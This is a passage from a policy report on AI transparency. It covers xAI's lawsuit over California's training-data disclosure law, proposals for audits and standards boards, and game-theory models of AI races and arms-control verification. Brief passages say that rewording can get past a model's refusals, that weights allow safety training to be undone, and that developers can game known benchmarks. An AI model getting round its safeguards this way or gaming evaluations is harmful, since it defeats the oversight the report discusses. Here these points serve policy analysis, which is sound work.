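xAI argues that the sources, size and types of its datasets are trade secrets, as are its methods of cleaning them. It objects much less to questions about matters such as copyright and personal information, as long as it can answer yes or no.

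Its boldest claim is that AB 2013 is a per se taking. Publication completely ends a trade secret owner's right to keep others out. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument over a trade secret. He also doubts that a general summary would reveal xAI's real secrets. For example, a company can say it filters its data without explaining how.

xAI argues in the alternative that the law is a regulatory taking. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, months before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and says it expected the usual legal protection for its secrets. Hattingh replies that California has long required disclosures about products such as cleaning fluids, cookware and pesticides. AI was also so new that a developer should have expected regulation.

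The reasoning in *Monsanto* suggests the answer may differ by model. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Its expectation of secrecy is more reasonable for the older models, but information about their data is probably worth less to competitors now, unless xAI still uses the same sources. Even for those models, California had made no specific promise like the one the EPA's rules gave Monsanto.

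*Reilly* supports xAI's position here. Judge Torruella held that Massachusetts had created a property right by protecting trade secrets in general, and could not eliminate that right by requiring disclosure by statute. But the tobacco companies were protecting ranked lists of ingredients for each brand, which are much more specific than anything AB 2013 clearly requires.

*Monsanto* helps xAI less on the law's purpose. xAI says AB 2013 mainly benefits competitors and so has no valid public purpose. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from Monsanto, even though competitors might be the most direct beneficiaries of the law it challenged.

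#### Compelled speech and vague terms

xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's right to stay silent as well as to speak. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. xAI says that AB 2013 is similar, and that customers learn more from tests of a finished model than from a list of its ingredients.

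xAI's remaining claim is that AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether the required summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

#### The March 2026 ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. To get a suspension, xAI had to show that it would probably win. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that xAI had a right to sue, because California had not ruled out action against it. He also accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret.

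But xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had even acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

xAI could defend its secrets without making them public, because courts can keep sensitive evidence confidential. xAI itself cites an order that protected OpenAI's training data in another lawsuit. It could still give more specific evidence later in the case.

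Its free-speech claim came closest to winning. The judge's reasoning appears at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because it gives people information that helps them choose a product. For instance, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data.

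Laws on commercial speech usually face an intermediate test. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. The judge did not believe that the summaries would be useless to every customer, but said that later evidence might show they had little value or that California was demanding more than necessary. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but that was not enough.

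He found the vagueness claim unconvincing, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

#### What the companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* argues that this made xAI's position harder, because xAI had to explain why it could not safely do the same. The article acknowledges that the judge did not fully spell out this point, so it is better read as a commentator's argument than as a ground for the ruling.

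The training-data summaries are very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also lists broad categories, including public internet data and material from third parties. Hattingh says that if xAI disclosed about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic had, it would be "highly unusual" for that amount of detail to be a trade secret.

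This weakens both xAI's claim that a summary would destroy its competitive advantage and California's claim that the summaries help people compare products. OpenAI describes the data for its systems as a group, so a customer can't use that description to choose between two of its models. An illustrator can't find out whether a company used a particular drawing either, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

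#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. In its written arguments, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replied that xAI had still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate precedent is probably mixed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

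xAI says that the drug-pricing law was also narrower, because it required a decision in each case about whether the public needed the information. AB 2013 applies to every developer it covers without any such decision. Judge Danielle Forrest raised a related concern at the hearing when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, so a victory for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends, which delays the evidence he said he needed. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

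### Secrets that leave with employees

Trade secret law also failed to help xAI against a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI revised its complaint in March, but Lin dismissed it in June and did not let xAI revise it again.

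According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports the judge's view that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Employers routinely ask such questions when they hire.

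The case ended before a trial, so nobody established what the employees had taken or told OpenAI. A company with better evidence, such as records of copied files that its competitor knowingly used, might win. But xAI could not get a remedy merely because people who knew its methods had joined a rival. Trade secrecy therefore gives a developer's investment limited protection, since those people may know far more than a public summary would contain.

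### Source code in trade agreements

Some international trade agreements give software companies a separate protection by forbidding governments to demand a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of letting it sell or use its software in their country. The United States, Mexico and Canada have such a rule in Article 19.16 of their trade agreement, the USMCA. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a narrower one.

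| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments may not demand as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code |
| Software covered | Software owned by a person or company from another member country | Mass-market software with such an owner, but not software used for critical infrastructure |
| Main exceptions | A regulator or court may require access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure | Commercial contracts may include terms on source code; governments may require changes to code so that it complies with the law; rules on patents still apply |

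The USMCA exception would let a regulator examine the code of an AI system it suspected of being dangerous. It may not let a government demand the code of every foreign model before release, because it refers to a "specific" investigation or inspection. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP has no equivalent exception, so a regulator would have to show that the software fell outside the article or rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover matters such as public safety and national security.

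These rules would not help xAI against California, because they protect only companies from other member countries and AB 2013 does not ask for source code. The rules also do not mention model weights or training data. Programmers do not write weights, so a government could argue that weights are not source code and that it may demand them without breaking either rule. A developer might reply that weights are part of an algorithm, but the USMCA protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in" source code.

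## The case for audits, disclosure and common standards

Supporters of audits and disclosure point out that a developer knows far more about its models than the people those models could seriously harm. The developer has the full test results, the records of safeguards that failed and the objections its staff raised before release. Many of the people at risk never chose to use the models and know only what the company tells them.

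Safety claims that outsiders can't check are a problem even if most developers are honest. Suppose two companies say they have thoroughly tested a new model for whether it helps with cyberattacks. One spent three months on the tests and the other spent a week. An outsider who can't check the claims will treat the two companies alike, so the careful one gets no credit for its extra work and releases its model nearly three months later. It will be tempted to test less next time. Under a common standard with outside checks, the careless company would have to do the same tests.

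Bommasani and colleagues also expect that if outsiders could see and verify each company's safety measures, a company that fell behind would attract scrutiny, and competition could become a "race to the top". They do not show this happening among AI developers.

Outsiders can currently verify very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

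Audits do not require a developer to publish its weights or code. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares them to financial audits, in which outside accountants see a company's internal records but keep them confidential. An AI auditor might read every result from a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons, while the public learns only whether the model stayed within the developer's stated limit.

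### Tobacco, oil and "trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues summarise their approach as "trust but verify". They argue that governments should draw on developers' expertise, because nobody else knows as much about the models, but have independent people check what developers say.

Their main warning comes from the tobacco industry. By the 1950s, independent researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The United States first required a warning on packets in 1966, and the companies lobbied successfully to keep it to a single line. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

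Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean that AI companies have the same motives, and note that many have asked for transparency and have published safety frameworks. They also focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so the cases can't show how often companies hide risks.

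The tobacco case also shows that publishing evidence may not be enough, since the companies cast doubt on research that anyone could read. But scientists could compare smokers with non-smokers without a cigarette company's permission. AI researchers often need a company's permission, because they can't otherwise test unreleased models, and many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research on released ones. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this work.

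Outside testing can also uncover risks that the developer has missed. Disclosure reveals only what a company already knows, and Bommasani and colleagues think no developer can fully understand such a new technology alone. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, and their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's own staff.

Seat belts are the most encouraging example for advocates of common standards. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968 despite opposition from manufacturers. The rule did not make cars unaffordable or American carmakers less competitive. It applied to every manufacturer, so none could save money by leaving the belts out. But AI developers have no comparable device to install that is proven to work and that an inspector can see.

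### The argument against security by obscurity

Most computer security specialists now reject "security by obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They have long experience with the objection that disclosure helps attackers, which AI developers may also raise.

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the whole system. Only the key, which works like a password, has to stay secret, and users can change it if it leaks. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used."

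Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it somewhat harder to attack. They object to making secrecy the main defence, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and an attacker may find it first.

Security specialists have developed two practices from this reasoning:

- **Open review of ciphers.** The US standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through public competitions. Entrants publish their full designs, and researchers everywhere try to break them over several rounds. Companies then use the winners, even in products whose other workings they keep secret.
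- **Coordinated disclosure.** A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Many companies now pay for such reports, although in earlier decades they often threatened the people who made them.

Open review can also expose an idea that does not work. Companies and governments once published "anonymised" records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then showed that people could be identified. Experts had already voiced doubts, but organisations changed their habits only after these demonstrations, when it was too late to withdraw the records they had published.

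#### How far the argument applies to AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers not to assume that the lessons of computer security apply to their field. They argue that publication helps defenders more when an adequate defence is possible, and helps attackers less when they would have discovered the information anyway.

Openness about ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that attackers can easily find software flaws themselves, while a patch usually removes a flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. It also tentatively concludes that publishing AI models is more likely to favour attackers as the models become more capable.

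One reason for audits, disclosure and common standards is that repairs to AI models are often incomplete. A developer can train a model to refuse a harmful request, but people may still get the same help by wording the request differently. Anyone with the weights can also reverse the safety training. A technique for getting around a model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who discovers one may have to warn all of them.

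Whether a flaw can be repaired also depends on how the company distributes its model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can change it for everyone at once, which is faster than waiting for customers to update their software. A company can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a repair will eventually be ready, so a researcher who finds a flaw that can't be repaired has no obvious date on which to publish.

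Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. It gives developers no reason to publish weights, because a company can replace a stolen key but can't make a stolen model useless to the thief. The principle is more relevant to safeguards. A company that says its safeguards work only while nobody knows their design is admitting that they are fragile, and should let a trusted outsider examine them.

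Hall and colleagues point out that people may learn to game an AI system once they know exactly which measure it was trained to maximise, and they know of no good equivalent in computer security. They also mention a proposal to compare AI with biosecurity instead, because experts in both fields may find weaknesses they can't easily fix. Governments would then take more responsibility for managing the danger.

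Experience in computer security provides good evidence for outside review and private reporting of flaws, but much weaker evidence for publishing every detail. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend making general information about risks public, but telling the people who can fix a specific vulnerability about it before anyone else.

### Three ways disclosure can fail

Some of the most detailed criticism of disclosure rules comes from people who support transparency. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions behind laws on training data. Five of its ten authors also worked on the California report.

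The first assumption is that the required information will serve the law's purpose. When it does not, Shen and colleagues call the mismatch a specification gap. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act mainly require descriptions of training data, but many questions cannot be answered from a description alone.

| What someone wants to know | What the developer would have to provide | Whether anyone could check it |
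|---|---|---|
| Whether the data include any personal information | A description of the datasets | Regulators may need the data, or may have to rely on complaints |
| Whether the data include one person's details or one artist's work | A search that answers yes or no for a given item | Only someone with access to the data could confirm the answers |
| Whether the data represent the people the model will serve | A large random sample, or all the data | An auditor could study a sample, but would need to know that the developer had not hand-picked it |
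| Whether workers who labelled the data received fair pay | Details of who did the work and what they earned | Customers currently have no way to check |

Disclosure rules go unenforced when nobody checks that the disclosures are accurate. Campaigners often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but American officials have struggled to police those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random sampling, though both employ many scientists. Few government agencies have comparable expertise in AI.

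Developers may also have good reason to say as little as possible. A company that admits to training on copyrighted books gives the copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Under the California law that would probably be used to enforce AB 2013, the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

The last problem is an impact gap, in which accurate information changes nothing. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to prevent predatory lending. Customers who do understand an AI disclosure may have no better product to choose, since most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame, more of them began listing it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too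 little.

Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to fix these rules. They say a law should have a clear goal, give one well-funded agency the job of enforcing it, set penalties in proportion to the harm and require companies to report in the same format on one website. It should also help journalists, researchers and charities interpret the information, since ordinary customers will rarely have time. Bommasani and colleagues respond in a similar way to the charge of "transparency washing", the use of disclosure as a substitute for real change, because they think public disclosure is more likely to lead to action if governments plan in advance how they will use it.

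The impact gap is probably less serious for audits, because the reader is a specialist who may be able to repeat a test or question the staff. But an audit still achieves little unless someone can act on bad findings.

### Standards that fall out of date

Manheim and colleagues support outside audits but think fixed standards can do harm because AI products change too quickly. Within about a year of launching ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced the model behind it and added image features, so a safety standard written for the original version would soon have missed much of what the product could do. New tools built by other people can also make an older model more dangerous. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which let existing language models carry out multi-step plans, something no developer's internal audit had tested for.

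A fixed limit can also become a target. If a regulator allows a model to score up to 20 on some scale of risk, and safety work costs money, developers have a reason to aim for 19.

Tests also lose value when developers know the questions. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. Even a developer that never trains on such questions can use them to pick the version of its model that scores best. Supporters of transparency must therefore accept some secrecy about tests, for much the same reason that the White House uses a classified process for its cyber tests.

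#### A standards board for AI audits

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards for AI audits. Their model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards and issues guidance when companies face new questions. The AI standards would consist mainly of broad principles, supported by some minimum rules. For example, a developer might have to show how it prevents misuse and how well its method works, instead of just confirming that it used a particular method. The developer could then adopt a better method without waiting for a new rule.

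Auditors would examine the company as well as the model. They might survey employees about risks and read internal reports of safety failures. A company with no such reports would worry them, because a careful developer should find problems before the auditors arrive. Auditors would also have to report a serious failure even if the developer fixed it during the audit. Otherwise, a company could submit an unsafe model, let the auditors find the faults and repair only those.

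An audit would establish facts, just as a financial audit can accurately show that a company is bankrupt. Lawmakers would decide what to require. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements but would have to publish those agreements, so that readers knew what the auditors could not tell them.

The proposal leaves difficult questions open, including who would pay for the board and how it would work across borders. Manheim and colleagues want developers to take part so that they will accept the standards, but this also gives developers a chance to weaken the standards. Manheim and colleagues admit that a board alone would not solve this problem. Accountants also have the advantage of measuring most things in money, while AI researchers have no agreed unit of danger.

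### Costs for smaller companies

Complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it may take a much bigger share of the small company's budget. Bommasani and colleagues and Shen and colleagues warn against rules that burden small companies but have little effect on large ones.

Large developers sometimes ask for common rules themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for national regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company might make such a proposal because it fears that careless rivals will undercut it, or because it can afford to comply more easily than they can.

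Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers already produce much of the information for their own use, so reporting it should be fairly cheap, especially if governments avoid asking for it twice. Lawmakers can also limit the strictest duties to companies above a threshold, set for example by training compute or number of users. This protects most start-ups, but a small company with an efficient training method might build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to change both the measure and the level at which the duties begin.

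## Whether a race is safer when rivals can see each other

Disclosure can show a developer's rivals both how carefully it works and how far ahead it is. Supporters of transparency hope that companies will compete to be safer once outsiders can compare their precautions. Critics fear that a company will cut precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind. Researchers have studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others do.

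*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

### A race between two teams

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, so if the winner chose s = 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

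A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap D and has a safety level of s. The follower can stay behind and hope that the leader's AI is safe, which gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Or it can win by cutting its own safety level to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D.

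Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without making overtaking worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can keep s as high as 0.4. If it tried 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake. If e rises to 1, the leader can keep s only at 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

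The follower's choice of safety level keeps the leader from being more careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the follower's safety level in this situation is 1 − e times the leader's. In the example with e = 0.5, the follower's level is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose the race if it took any extra precaution.

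### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, so cutting precautions affects who wins less.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

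| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, because its carelessness matters only if it wins. If it doesn't know its position, it has to assume that it may well win, so it is more careful.

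Developers probably could not be kept that ignorant today. Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption fitted AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not which methods would work. Developers now test their models constantly, so the realistic choice is whether what they learn stays private or becomes public.

Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on µ and enmity. With private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, even a very capable leader takes large risks if its nearest rival is close. As µ grows, it becomes unlikely that two teams are close, but even less likely that both are weak, so private knowledge is safer in both rows where µ is 2. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the top row.

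Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This supports Bostrom's worry about openness that brings more developers to the front of the race. But when capabilities are private and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

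### What the rivals cannot see or promise

In this model, "public information" covers only capability. The teams can't check each other's precautions or make an agreement that depends on them, and audits are mainly meant to make both possible.

In the example with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2 if they have no agreement. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But if they agreed to do this and the leader complied, the follower could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader therefore needs to detect such a cut in time to respond.

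If enmity is 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's safe success, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless the leader offers it something, such as a share of the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to achieve.

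The model also treats capability as fixed, so a team can learn how capable its rival is without getting better itself. In practice, a developer that publishes a training method helps its rivals catch up, which reduces D.

### When luck decides the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding a number, m, that measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is 0, both teams are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time if m is 5 and 73% of the time if m is 10. As m grows, the result approaches that of the original model.

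In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. When capabilities are public, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut precautions sharply. If luck matters a lot, cutting precautions only slightly improves a rival's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful.

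Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and extra effort was more likely to pay off. Publishing a capability might therefore be fairly safe early in a race but dangerous near the end.

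In both versions so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter. They find that everyone takes more risks, because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Frontier AI is probably closer to this version, since several companies release powerful models within months of each other.

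#### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. Two involve secrecy:

- **Intercontinental missiles.** In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production of missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
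- **South Africa's nuclear weapons.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far the programme had got, and no race followed.

In the other two cases, the rivals' capabilities were public. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and revived a delayed satellite project. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind and have chosen not to compete.

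These cases fit the model imperfectly. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, after learning it was ahead, so a mistaken belief about the Soviet Union can't explain most of the build-up. States may also have joined the treaty because they wanted help with civilian nuclear power or feared punishment. The four cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they can't test the theory because researchers chose them to illustrate it.

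### Models from 2025 and 2026

Many newer models concern whether rivals could agree to slow down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) imagine two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

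In a race between two equally capable states where the winner gets everything and a small lead matters a good deal (equivalent to m = 10), the paper's formulas imply that each state would pause alongside a pausing rival if it thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, both states would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each therefore most needs to know whether the other has really stopped.

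If luck matters more (m = 5), the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause becomes easier. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also help, but they have not modelled it. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that rivals may rush to get ahead of each other even though a catastrophe would hurt both.

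*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to limit their pace but learn of each other's new capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build by using a new model internally before its rivals respond, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement. Prompt disclosure of internal models would therefore help such an agreement hold. Without an agreement, it might instead push rivals to speed up.

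Some evidence also comes from people playing simplified races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game. In each round, a company develops either safely, which moves it forward one step at some cost, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps. Nobody knows in advance when the race will end. When it does, the company in front wins a prize but risks a setback, which is more likely the more unsafe choices it has made.

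In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players reacted to falling behind and to their rivals' unsafe moves. Their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose the unsafe option once the researchers controlled for their position and earlier events in the game. The paper recommends better transparency and monitoring, but both players had the same information throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have played more safely with less information.

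States may also worry about what a rival intends to do with a powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince a weaker state that it won't abuse that advantage. If the weaker state isn't convinced, it may attack first. Proof that the leader is far ahead could therefore make conflict more likely, unless it comes with believable evidence of restraint.

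In most of these models, who knows what is fixed in advance, but real competitors partly decide how much their rivals know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### Why arms control agreements are rare

States have long faced the problem of proving that they are keeping an agreement without exposing themselves to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They note that an arms race costs both sides a great deal and often leaves neither much stronger, so both should prefer an agreement. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they fail to make one, because a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

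In their model, one state might build weapons and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. Any agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state doesn't cheat. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If inspections reveal only whether the first state is cheating, some level of monitoring always works, however tempting cheating is. If they also reveal where that state's defences are weak, there may be no level that meets both conditions.

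Rivals don't need inspections to verify an arms agreement if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft and only intrusive inspections could have detected the switch. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

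Iraq is the most disputed of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had stopped its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. A common explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States had used earlier inspection teams for spying, and his officials discussed the danger in recorded meetings with him. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he had something to hide.

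The superpowers sometimes found ways to verify arms limits without exposing other military secrets. Satellites helped make the SALT I agreement of the 1970s possible by letting each side count the other's fixed missile launchers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections, because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty had narrower inspections, and American officials devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

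The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose in important cases. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics also matters, because changes of leadership or social unrest can create enough uncertainty to make rivals agree to limits they had previously avoided.

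#### How hard AI would be to monitor

Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most intrusive when an agreement limits something small, quick to produce or hard to tell apart from civilian equipment. They say cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships. AI software has all three features. Another difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, states don't want an agreement to restrict the valuable civilian ones.

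The data centres that train the largest models are more like warships, since they are big and take a long time to build. But someone watching from outside can't easily tell what the computers are doing. An inspector who could read the code and data would learn much more, including techniques that a rival state would like to have. An agreement on AI would therefore benefit greatly from inspection methods that, like the missile sensor, reveal only whether the other side is complying.

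Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side is keeping the agreement. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep spies out, and American spying in Iraq made that trust harder to establish.

### Which information calms a race

Information has different effects depending on what it reveals and on what the rivals can do with it.

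| What rivals learn | Likely effect on the race | When this is most likely |
|---|---|---|
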